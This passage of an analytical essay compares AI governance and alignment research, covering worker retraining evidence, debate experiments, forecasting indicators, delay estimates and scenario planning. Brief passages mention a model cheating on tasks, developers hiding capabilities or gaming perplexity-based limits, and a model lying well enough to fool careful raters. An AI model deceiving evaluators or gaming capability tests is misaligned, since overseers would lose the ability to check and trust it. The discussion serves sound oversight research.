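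Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the companies now building AI, so the five twelfths is not an estimate of any real danger. The mechanism is the useful part, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for, such as whether companies shorten their tests after a competitor's release.

### What happened to people who retrained

Economists can use data on real workers and firms to measure how AI changes work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents grew. By August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. Because the study followed the same people over time, better workers adopting AI first can't explain this rise, but it could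 reflect employees taking up new tools when they started busier projects. Staff at an AI company are also not typical of workers in general.

Broader data have a similar weakness. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, according to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the newsletter Work Shift. The gap was 13% a year earlier. The research could not establish that AI was the cause, and even if it had, a labour minister would still need to know which policies would help.

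Retraining is the most popular answer to job losses from AI, among economists and AI experts as well as the public. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, investigated whether it would work if AI displaced many workers. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises their findings. They combined 56 randomised American studies in a meta-analysis, which pools results to estimate an average effect, and added experimental evidence from Europe. Claude Opus extracted the programmes' features and results from the studies.

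The trials mostly involved young or low-income jobseekers, who trained for about six months for work such as welding, IT support or assisting nurses. According to Anthropic's summary, being offered a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and annual earnings by roughly $1,000. Work Shift puts the gains at about two points and $800. Each place cost about $13,000. The government recovers more than half of that through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even when participants' gains are included.

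A government facing mass unemployment needs a program to do more than break even. Paying for places for a million displaced workers would cost $13 billion, and 20,000 to 30,000 more of them would have jobs as a result. That is $430,000 to $650,000 per additional job, before counting the recovered money or the higher pay of people who would have found work anyway. Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

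A few "sector programmes" did much better. They screen applicants intensively, let employers help decide what to teach, and place people directly into jobs in a growing industry. Some raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. But attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because good relations with local employers can take years to build. Sector programmes also don't suit displaced professionals, who may need several years of study to regain their old incomes.

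The average may be too optimistic for the situation Roodman and Massenkoff had in mind. A trial compares people who were offered training with people who were not, so if a trained welder gets a job that an untrained one would otherwise have had, the trial records a gain even though total employment is the same. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found this happening with job-search help in France, mainly where jobs were scarce. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, in a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that did not use random assignment, found positive returns to training, including for workers exposed to AI. Those gains came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff, whereas after a wave of AI layoffs they would presumably have plenty of applicants.

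*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper covering more than 23 million participation records, found that the main federal retraining scheme rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate. Many went back to their old field. Most of the successes were wage gains, which may partly reflect recovery that would have happened anyway, since someone who enrols just after losing a $50,000 job will often earn more two years later with or without a course.

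Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to support people who lost their jobs to imports, but it missed many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Roodman and Massenkoff still thought a similar scheme worth considering for workers who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI, because income support and job-search help give them time to recover. However, employers may not admit that AI was the reason for a job loss.

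A government can't use trials alone to decide which local programme to expand. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* that less than 1% of about 5,000 American job training programmes have had randomised trials. They trained a machine learning model on tax records to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme, then checked the resulting estimates against 37 trials and found a correlation of 0.93. The typical error of the model-based estimates was $2,073, slightly below the trials' $2,126, because the much larger sample made up for some bias.

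The new method made it possible to estimate effects where nobody had run a trial. A trial of the sector programme Year Up United in 2013 and 2014 found a gain of $9,627 a year. The method estimated a gain of $10,116 for the same people, but $5,198 for those who enrolled in 2007 and $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. Effects also differed greatly between cities. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in the methods' success, though the comparison with the trials is a demanding check. The estimates rely on the method's errors in a new setting being similar to those in the 37 trials, which might not be true if AI causes mass displacement of workers.

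The agenda of Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund takes up the review's main recommendation, which was to expand a leading programme quickly for a specific group and measure the results. Anthropic suggests a "fire drill" in which selected programmes grow rapidly to serve jobseekers across one state. Retraining falls under one of the fund's five priorities. The others are how firms introduce AI, income support, ownership stakes for workers, and public investment. Many of the ideas come from the economic policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, whose scenarios range from modest growth to a doubling of output with collapsing wages.

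The fund expects to spend between $5 million and $30 million on most projects, which may be too little to detect a small effect from job training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 70% to 72.5%, a trial needs about 5,100 people in each group. Training one group at $13,000 per person would cost $67 million. A trial of a sector programme with three times the effect could be about a ninth of the size, so it makes sense for the fund to look for large effects.

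The design of a fire drill also matters. If every jobseeker in the state can enrol at once, researchers have nobody to compare them with and would have to depend on a method like Chetty's. Offering places a year earlier in randomly chosen counties would give a better comparison and might show whether trained workers displace untrained ones. Neither design would show how the programme performs when jobs are scarce, unless they happen to be scarce that year.

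Some of the fund's questions don't suit trials. Nobody can randomly assign a national AI tax to half an economy, and a two-year income pilot can't reveal how people would live if they expected never to work again. Anthropic says it will pay for creative pilots where trials would add little, and it wants grantees to publish early findings. The company is also choosing which remedies to study for harm its own products may cause, including taxes it might have to pay, so governments should also fund some of this research.

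### Experiments with human judges

Alignment researchers need to study people too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that a method for learning human values by questioning people depends on how well people answer. Debate between AI systems, for example, could lead to better verdicts if the judge changes their mind when someone exposes a bias, but worse ones if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed. Irving and Askell suspected that debate might help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it, but they didn't know which side most people fall on.

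AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge. In a prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest player usually won these informal games. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell then let judges ask questions. They also asked whether researchers can identify or train "superjudges", and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another.

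Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a text they had not read, relying on the debaters' arguments and short quotations. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more skilled single advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging because debate would have to work with debaters much cleverer than the judge.

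By 2025, AI systems could replace human debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had AI systems argue over factual claims about it. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream views and under 5% for sceptics, who began further from the truth. Irving and Askell had feared that debate might make such judges less accurate, but the sceptics' accuracy did not fall.

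What an AI assistant shows people also affects how much they rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A company that wants people to supervise its models could use this result immediately.

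All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise have scored the judges. Companies would need debate most for questions whose answers they cannot check. The experiments therefore support debate but do not show that it would work on those questions, much as a retraining trial in a strong economy supports retraining but does not show that it would work in a slump.

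Methods are a poor way to separate the two fields. Alignment researchers run psychology experiments, and UK AISI lists cognitive science among the Alignment Project's research areas. Armstrong and colleagues, meanwhile, studied competition between developers using only algebra. It is more useful to compare how strong the evidence can be on each question.

### Four standards of proof

A theorem's conclusion is certain if its assumptions hold, but checking the proof, even by computer, does not test any assumptions about people. Researchers still have to find out whether real companies face a trade-off like *x* − *s*, as Armstrong and colleagues' racing model assumes, and whether real judges can do what the debate theorems require.

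Experiments on an AI model are easy to repeat. If a model cheats in 60 of 1,000 runs, its true rate on that task is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%, and another laboratory with access to the model can check the result. The result may not hold for a different task or for the next version of the model, so a claim about AI systems in general needs to be replicated on several of them.

Causal estimates from social programmes are harder to get than results from experiments on models, and they can also fail to hold under new conditions. The standard error on the Year Up United result was $891, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $7,900 to $11,400. Chetty and colleagues' estimate is well below that range for people who enrolled in 2007 and above it for those who enrolled in 2017. The trial was sound, but an official who applied its result to another year could have been wrong by thousands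 of dollars. Repeating a programme trial also takes years, while many experiments on a model take days.

A single historical case is weak support for a general claim about causes, but it can refute a claim that something never happens. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, which is a counterexample to the claim that a leading power would never make such an offer about its most important weapon. The Soviet Union refused the conditions attached, so the case doesn't show that a similar offer on AI would succeed. Governments considering a worldwide halt to AI development will have to combine a few cases like this one with models and their own judgement.

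## What forecasting does in each kind of agenda

A government considering a worldwide halt to AI development cannot test one first, so it has to rely partly on forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive and how long a halt would delay them. Governance researchers therefore tend to treat forecasts as results their field should produce, while alignment researchers mostly use them as assumptions about which systems to prepare for.

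### Forecasts as results and as assumptions

Dafoe gave one of the nine numbered sections of his 2018 agenda to assessing AI progress, by which he meant measuring, modelling and forecasting it. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) is a list of forecasting questions, with recommendations to the funder Open Philanthropy. Its headings include deliberately slowing AI progress and the opinions of researchers and the public. It marks some questions as suited to Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities. Many of these estimates together could improve people's models of what AI will do to the world, even though a single one may mean little.

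The UK AI Security Institute's current alignment agenda, by contrast, uses a forecast as a premise. Its entry on debate assumes that AI systems will outgrow people's ability to check their answers, and none of the work the entry describes would estimate when this will happen.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, states its assumptions about the future before proposing any research. It assumes that developers will keep using roughly the current methods, that AI systems will not stop improving when they match the best people, and that very capable systems could plausibly exist by 2030. It also assumes that AI may speed up AI research, but that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a matching jump in computing power or effort.

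These assumptions determine which research DeepMind considers worthwhile. It prefers safety measures that engineers can add quickly to existing training methods, because time may be short. It also expects no sudden jumps in capability, so it thinks researchers can test those measures on today's models and find the flaws as capabilities grow. If there is a sudden jump, a measure could pass every test and then fail on the first model whose failure would be serious. DeepMind gives evidence for its assumptions, but its agenda is about what to do if they hold.

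A perfect forecast of AI progress would answer several of Dafoe's questions but solve none of the ten subproblems on debate, though it might change how urgently people worked on them.

Both fields have exceptions. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, included forecasting the effects of AI among its technical priorities. In governance, Dafoe assumed the timing in his opening scenario of a laboratory close to superhuman AI. *Forecasting AI progress* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2020) is an agenda for research on forecasting itself, meant to help people plan work on both AI safety and AI governance. Its questions came from a Delphi process, in which experts typically give their opinions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own.

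### What makes a good target for a forecast

A forecast of "advanced AI" is hard to score and slow to come due. Forecasters therefore often predict an indicator, an observable event or measure that suggests something more important is near or has happened. In an appendix, Dafoe listed six requirements for these targets:

- Relevant: the target should point to an important economic, security or technical achievement, such as AI that could replace a large group of workers or carry out powerful cyberattacks.
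- Accurate: people should see the indicator when the important event has happened or nearly happened, and not otherwise.
- Well specified: judges should later agree on whether it happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's version of this test is whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it meant.
- Uncertain in the near term: if every target has less than a 1% chance of happening soon, forecasters will learn little when none does. They learn most from targets with a chance near 50%.
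- Informative about the long term: people who forecast the target well should also be better at forecasting more distant events. Dafoe called this being "epistemically temporally fractal".
- Informative as a set: targets should cover different routes to important achievements, and one should not simply follow from another.

Some of these requirements conflict. A score on a mathematics test is easy to specify but may have little bearing on jobs, while "AI transforms the economy" is relevant but two judges could disagree for years about whether it had happened. Dafoe also allowed an exception to the fourth requirement. An event that everybody else is confident won't happen is still a useful target for someone who thinks it has a fair chance.

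For accuracy, Dafoe wanted an indicator that almost always gives a signal when the important event has occurred or nearly occurred, and almost never gives one otherwise. If *E* is the event and *Y* is the signal, this means that P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) should both be close to 1.

As an illustration, suppose *E* is that a company has a model able to do the work of its own AI researchers, and *Y* is a high score on a test of research tasks. Before seeing the score, an official thinks *E* has a 10% chance. The test catches 90% of such models, and 5% of less capable models also pass. By Bayes' rule,

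P(*E* | *Y*) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%.

Now suppose developers learn to train for the test, so that 30% of the less capable models pass. The same score then raises the probability only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. The indicator is now much weaker, even though the same share of capable models pass as before.

False alarms matter so much here because *E* is unlikely to begin with. In 1,000 such cases, 900 would involve a less capable model, so even a small error rate among them produces many misleading passes. Catching every capable model would raise the original 67% only to 69%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 91%.

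Developers may also want to hide a capability, for example to avoid a rule that applies above some threshold. If the test catches 90% of capable models, a low score reduces the official's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If developers can hide the capability so well that the test catches only 30%, the same score reduces the estimate only to about 8%.

AI companies are discussing an indicator with this weakness. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of about ten.

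In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity. He considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also leaves out what a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, when developers train it to write code or solve scientific problems.

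Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, showed how a developer could cheat such a limit. A model could remain very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gave Z zero probability, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, and it would look incapable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from a legitimate change in training. They also worried that companies could keep finding better algorithms while a limit held, then use all of them at once when it ended.

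Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as one policy among several, because the standard could be amended as problems appeared. That seems right if auditors can read the training code and data. Without such auditors, a limit would give companies a reason to distort a metric that researchers now find useful for forecasting.

### How the forecasts turned out

Dafoe took his own figures from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace, Dafoe and others published in 2017. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than people at every task within a decade, and about 25% within two. The survey's combined estimate was a 50% chance within 45 years. But when researchers were asked about automating all human jobs, the estimate was about 120 years. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the difference of about 75 years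 seems to come from the wording alone.

Dafoe warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. Nobody had shown that the respondents' probabilities were calibrated, meaning that events they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. The respondents were also specialists in building AI, with no particular skill in forecasting or in judging the progress of the whole field.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to get better forecasts by recruiting people with a track record. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in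 July 2025.

When the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy also had no clear connection with how much danger people expected from AI by 2100. This is a problem for Dafoe's fifth requirement, because accuracy on these questions did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

The institute also runs LEAP, a panel that repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. In October 2026, he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

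| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that the best model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
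| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on both tests were higher than the panel's average, so most people missed by more than he did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

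He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled its score, and an equal improvement later could take it from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a gain of two points would expect 12%.

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may err in the other direction and prove too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

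In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. The scenario mostly overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they published the individual predictions. *AI 2027* also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

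### What one-sided errors mean for policy

If forecasters err independently, some too early and some too late, an official can reduce the error by averaging their forecasts. If each of ten forecasts is typically off by 12 months, their average is typically off by about 4 months (12/√10). But if all ten are 12 months too late because the forecasters expected the same trend to slow down, the average is also 12 months too late, and adding a hundred more forecasts based on that expectation won't correct it.

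A policy that depends on such an average will probably also be late. Suppose forecasters expect AI systems to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks in 24 months, and protecting hospitals takes 12. A ministry that starts 12 months from now would finish just in time if the forecast is right. If the capability arrives after 16 months instead, the hospitals will be exposed for eight months.

The middle forecast is often the wrong one to plan around. Suppose each month that a safeguard is early causes a loss of *a*, and each month that it is late causes a loss of *b*. The expected loss is lowest if the safeguard is ready when the chance that the danger has already arrived is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If being late is four times as harmful as being early, that chance is 20%, so the ministry should use the date that forecasters consider only 20% likely to be too late. If forecasters have systematically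 expected dangers later than they arrived, even that date leaves too little time.

Moving every forecast a year earlier to correct for this would be a mistake, though. The results in Todd's table are not all independent, because the same improvements in AI models raised several of the scores. Dafoe's sixth requirement was meant to avoid this problem. Forecasters also adjust, and Todd says his own predictions became more accurate after the end of 2025. Forecasters were about right on unemployment, so a labour ministry that had applied the correction there might have spent its retraining money on people who still had jobs.

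Forecasts can change within months, faster than legislatures can rewrite laws. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that in three months Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. His reasons included new models, a revised measure of the tasks they could do, and his impression of one particular model. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's whole human research staff, would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

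Policymakers can tie rules to measured capabilities instead of dates, so that a safeguard becomes compulsory when models can complete tasks of a certain length. The threshold must leave time to build the safeguard. Kokotajlo estimated in April that the length of coding tasks models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, if danger begins at eight-hour tasks and the safeguard takes a year to build, work has to start three doublings earlier, when models can complete one-hour tasks. Such a rule reduces the need to forecast dates, but it depends on an indicator that developers may have a reason to game.

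### How long a delay postpones danger

Officials usually want to know what will happen if they do something, which calls for a conditional forecast. Anthropic recently gave forecasters a case to work on when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive announced the delay in late November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that the delay is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

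The AI Futures Project responded the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the project's model gave a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which he thought was slightly too low.

The project's model simulates how computing power, research and automation drive one another. As AI systems take over more research, progress speeds up and produces AI systems that are better at research. A central input is how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a company needs to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described three ways to estimate this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The original method used the length of the tasks that models can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough to automate coding. The second uses revenue. The third, which they prefer,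 uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles and extend the trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, two doublings of the extra 0.5 would make them three times as fast.

Forecasters can then run the forecasting model with and without a policy and compare the dates. Lifland assumed that research would continue during the six weeks, which explains much of why 42 days without the new model can delay progress by only 2 or 3 days. If not having the new model made Anthropic's research 6% slower for six weeks, for example, the company would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. This is a rough illustration, not the project's calculation, but it shows that the delay depends mainly on how much the new model would have sped up research.

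Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of each waiting period if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. For the longer one, he generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same forecasting model for a later milestone, superintelligence.

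| Measure | Milestone | Median or estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
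| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |

Repeated two-week waits have more effect than a single six-week delay because each late model also delays the research behind the next. The effect is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that gaining a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At the rate implied by Gould and Bostock's two results, postponing superintelligence by one year would take a wait of about six months.

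Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also had a low opinion of the 14-day wait, which he reached without a detailed model. He assumed six more generations of Claude before AI reached a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days at most. A critic can therefore doubt the AI Futures Project's equations and still conclude that the promised wait is short.

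One objection to the 2-to-3-day estimate is that it leaves out part of what Anthropic did. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow progress by more than the delay alone and might make the resulting models safer. The delay was also not mainly meant to postpone dangerous capabilities, and six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrived on the same day.

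The effect of a delay also depends on how other companies react. If a rival was going to reach the dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone it at all. If rivals copy the delay, it could have a larger effect than the estimate suggests, and Amodei's strategy depends on companies copying one another's good practices. Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before a longer one is necessary. All of this is very hard to forecast from trends in computing power.

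The project's changing dates are a weaker objection than they seem. If its model's dates are a year too early both with and without the delay, the gap between them could still be about right. But an error in how strongly research depends on the newest model would not cancel out. In the rough illustration above, a slowdown of 20% instead of 6% would raise the loss from two and a half days to more than eight.

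Nobody will be able to score the estimate as Todd scored his either, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. The best available check is to have several groups build separate models and see where they disagree. Gould and Bostock used the project's own model, so their results show that others can reproduce its conclusions but don't show that its assumptions are right. Lifland's group also favours a much stronger policy, a pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China, so it has some reason to find a short delay inadequate. Despite these doubts, the estimate is useful to a legislator, because it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 for a single six-week delay to gain a year.

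### Planning for several futures

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill on events this rare.

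Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares their view with *AI 2027* and explains why a middle ground is hard to find. An official who averaged the two views might prepare for superintelligence in the 2040s, which neither side expects.

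The alternative is to describe several futures and look for policies that do tolerably well in all of them. MIRI's governance agenda does part of this by sorting its questions under four scenarios, though it has a clear favourite. Here is a simple example with invented values, where a higher number is better:

| Policy | Value if progress is fast | Value if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on AI research | 10 | −6 |
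| Audits, incident reports and better security | 6 | 2 |
| Waiting for more evidence | −10 | 3 |

Audits and security fall 4 short of the best policy if progress is fast and 1 short if it is slow. Strict limits could fall 9 short, and waiting could fall 20 short. Someone who wants to avoid a large mistake would therefore choose audits and security without estimating any probabilities.

Probabilities still matter at the extremes. With these values, strict limits have the highest expected value if fast progress is more than about 67% likely, waiting has the highest if it is less than about 6% likely, and audits have the highest anywhere in between. Two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 60% should therefore both recommend audits, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. Lifland and his colleagues, who expect superhuman AI researchers next year, are probably above the upper threshold,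 and better forecasts could help show whether they are right.

A group can also use a scenario to recommend a course of action. The AI Futures Project calls its latest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Because the scenario is detailed, critics can object to a particular step, such as how one government would check on the other, without first agreeing on how likely the whole scenario is.

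Scenario planning has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the scenarios. In 2024, most AI researchers would have agreed with a planner who left out the possibility of an AI system solving a famous mathematical problem within two years.

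## Problems to solve and questions to answer

Technical researchers can often answer a question conclusively, with a proof, a counterexample or a method that works. Li and colleagues, for example, proved how many questions a certain kind of debate protocol needs, which settled that point for good. Much governance research ends instead with a best guess that is good enough to act on. A forecaster who gives a date for superhuman AI may have to revise it whenever a new model appears.

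A best guess can be useful even if it later turns out to be wrong. An official who must decide on Friday whether to require audits needs the most reasonable view available then. A 70% chance of being right may be enough for that decision, but a mathematician would need more to establish a theorem.

### Karnofsky's actionable questions

Holden Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, listed 11 questions in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* and made a detailed case that "well-argued, best-guess answers" to them would help people spend money and effort much better. The title refers to his view that AI could make this century the most important in history.

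One of his questions is how hard alignment will be. With good arguments that it will be very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and on getting developers to cooperate. With good arguments that it won't be, they could back the countries, companies or people most likely to use powerful AI wisely, and even help them move faster. These strategies work against each other. Helping a careful company move faster can intensify a race, while a general push for caution may slow the careful company more than its rivals. Funders therefore have trouble choosing between the strategies when they don't know how hard alignment will be.

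Karnofsky contrasted this with most alignment research, in which people pursue a particular line of work and follow their intuitions about what is worthwhile. He called that research enormously valuable, but he also wanted somebody to compare the approaches so that funders and researchers could decide where to put their money and time. He knew of fewer than ten people doing such comparisons, even part-time, and guessed that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like his.

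Four of the 11 questions are about alignment. Karnofsky asked how difficult it is, which experimental results would change people's estimates of that difficulty, which well-defined research would help with the hardest parts, and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. The other seven are about strategy and the pace of change. They include what a realistic good outcome would look like and how funders who care about the long term should invest. The investment question has an unusually clear payoff, since one extra percentage point of return a year on $10 billion comes to about $1 billion over ten years.

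The questions about well-defined research and the prize are odd because they are written for funders, but a good answer to either would be a problem for a researcher to solve, perhaps a complexity theorist. Before offering $1 billion, a funder would have to say exactly what wins the prize and rule out entries that meet its wording but not its purpose. UK AISI did something similar when it broke alignment proposals into subproblems for specialists.

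Karnofsky's appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, suggests how to start. To study how difficult alignment is, he would imagine that developers could suddenly build transformative AI within a few months using current techniques. He would then write down the best safety plan he could think of, estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and ask critics why they disagree.

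For the question about experiments, he would begin with a deliberately naive proposal. Developers could train a language model to give answers that hurried raters judge helpful, honest and harmless, and then ask raters with more time whether the answers hold up. If they do, that is some evidence that training made the model honest rather than just good at fooling hurried people. The researcher then explains in detail what is wrong with the proposal. One flaw is that a good enough liar would fool the careful raters too. The researcher designs a new experiment to deal with that flaw, criticises it in turn, and continues.

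Neither procedure has an obvious end. In 2022 Karnofsky did not expect anyone to publish a definitive answer about how difficult alignment is within the next few years. He thought someone new to such a question should aim to have a rough draft after a few months that argues for one useful, non-obvious point. He also preferred an imperfect attempt at the whole question to a careful report on a small part of it. His example was the "biological anchors" report, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive partly by comparing computers with brains. Its author handled many steps imperfectly, and other researchers have since written reports on those steps.

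A commenter on the post thought the question about difficulty was too general. The commenter proposed working backwards from a particular disaster by asking what kind of system caused it, which current systems it developed from, and what engineers or organisations could have done differently. This would produce narrower questions that are easier to answer, though it would miss any disaster nobody has thought of. The commenter also doubted Karnofsky's claim that a talented generalist could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year, because such a person would also have to understand how engineers make AI systems more capable.

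The larger difficulty may be finding people to do the work. A grantmaker commented on the post that many people supported others in trying to answer these questions, but few had put substantial effort into them.

### Problems without final solutions

Planners ran into the same difficulty long before AI governance existed. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that social problems have no solutions "in the sense of definitive and objective answers". They called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation.

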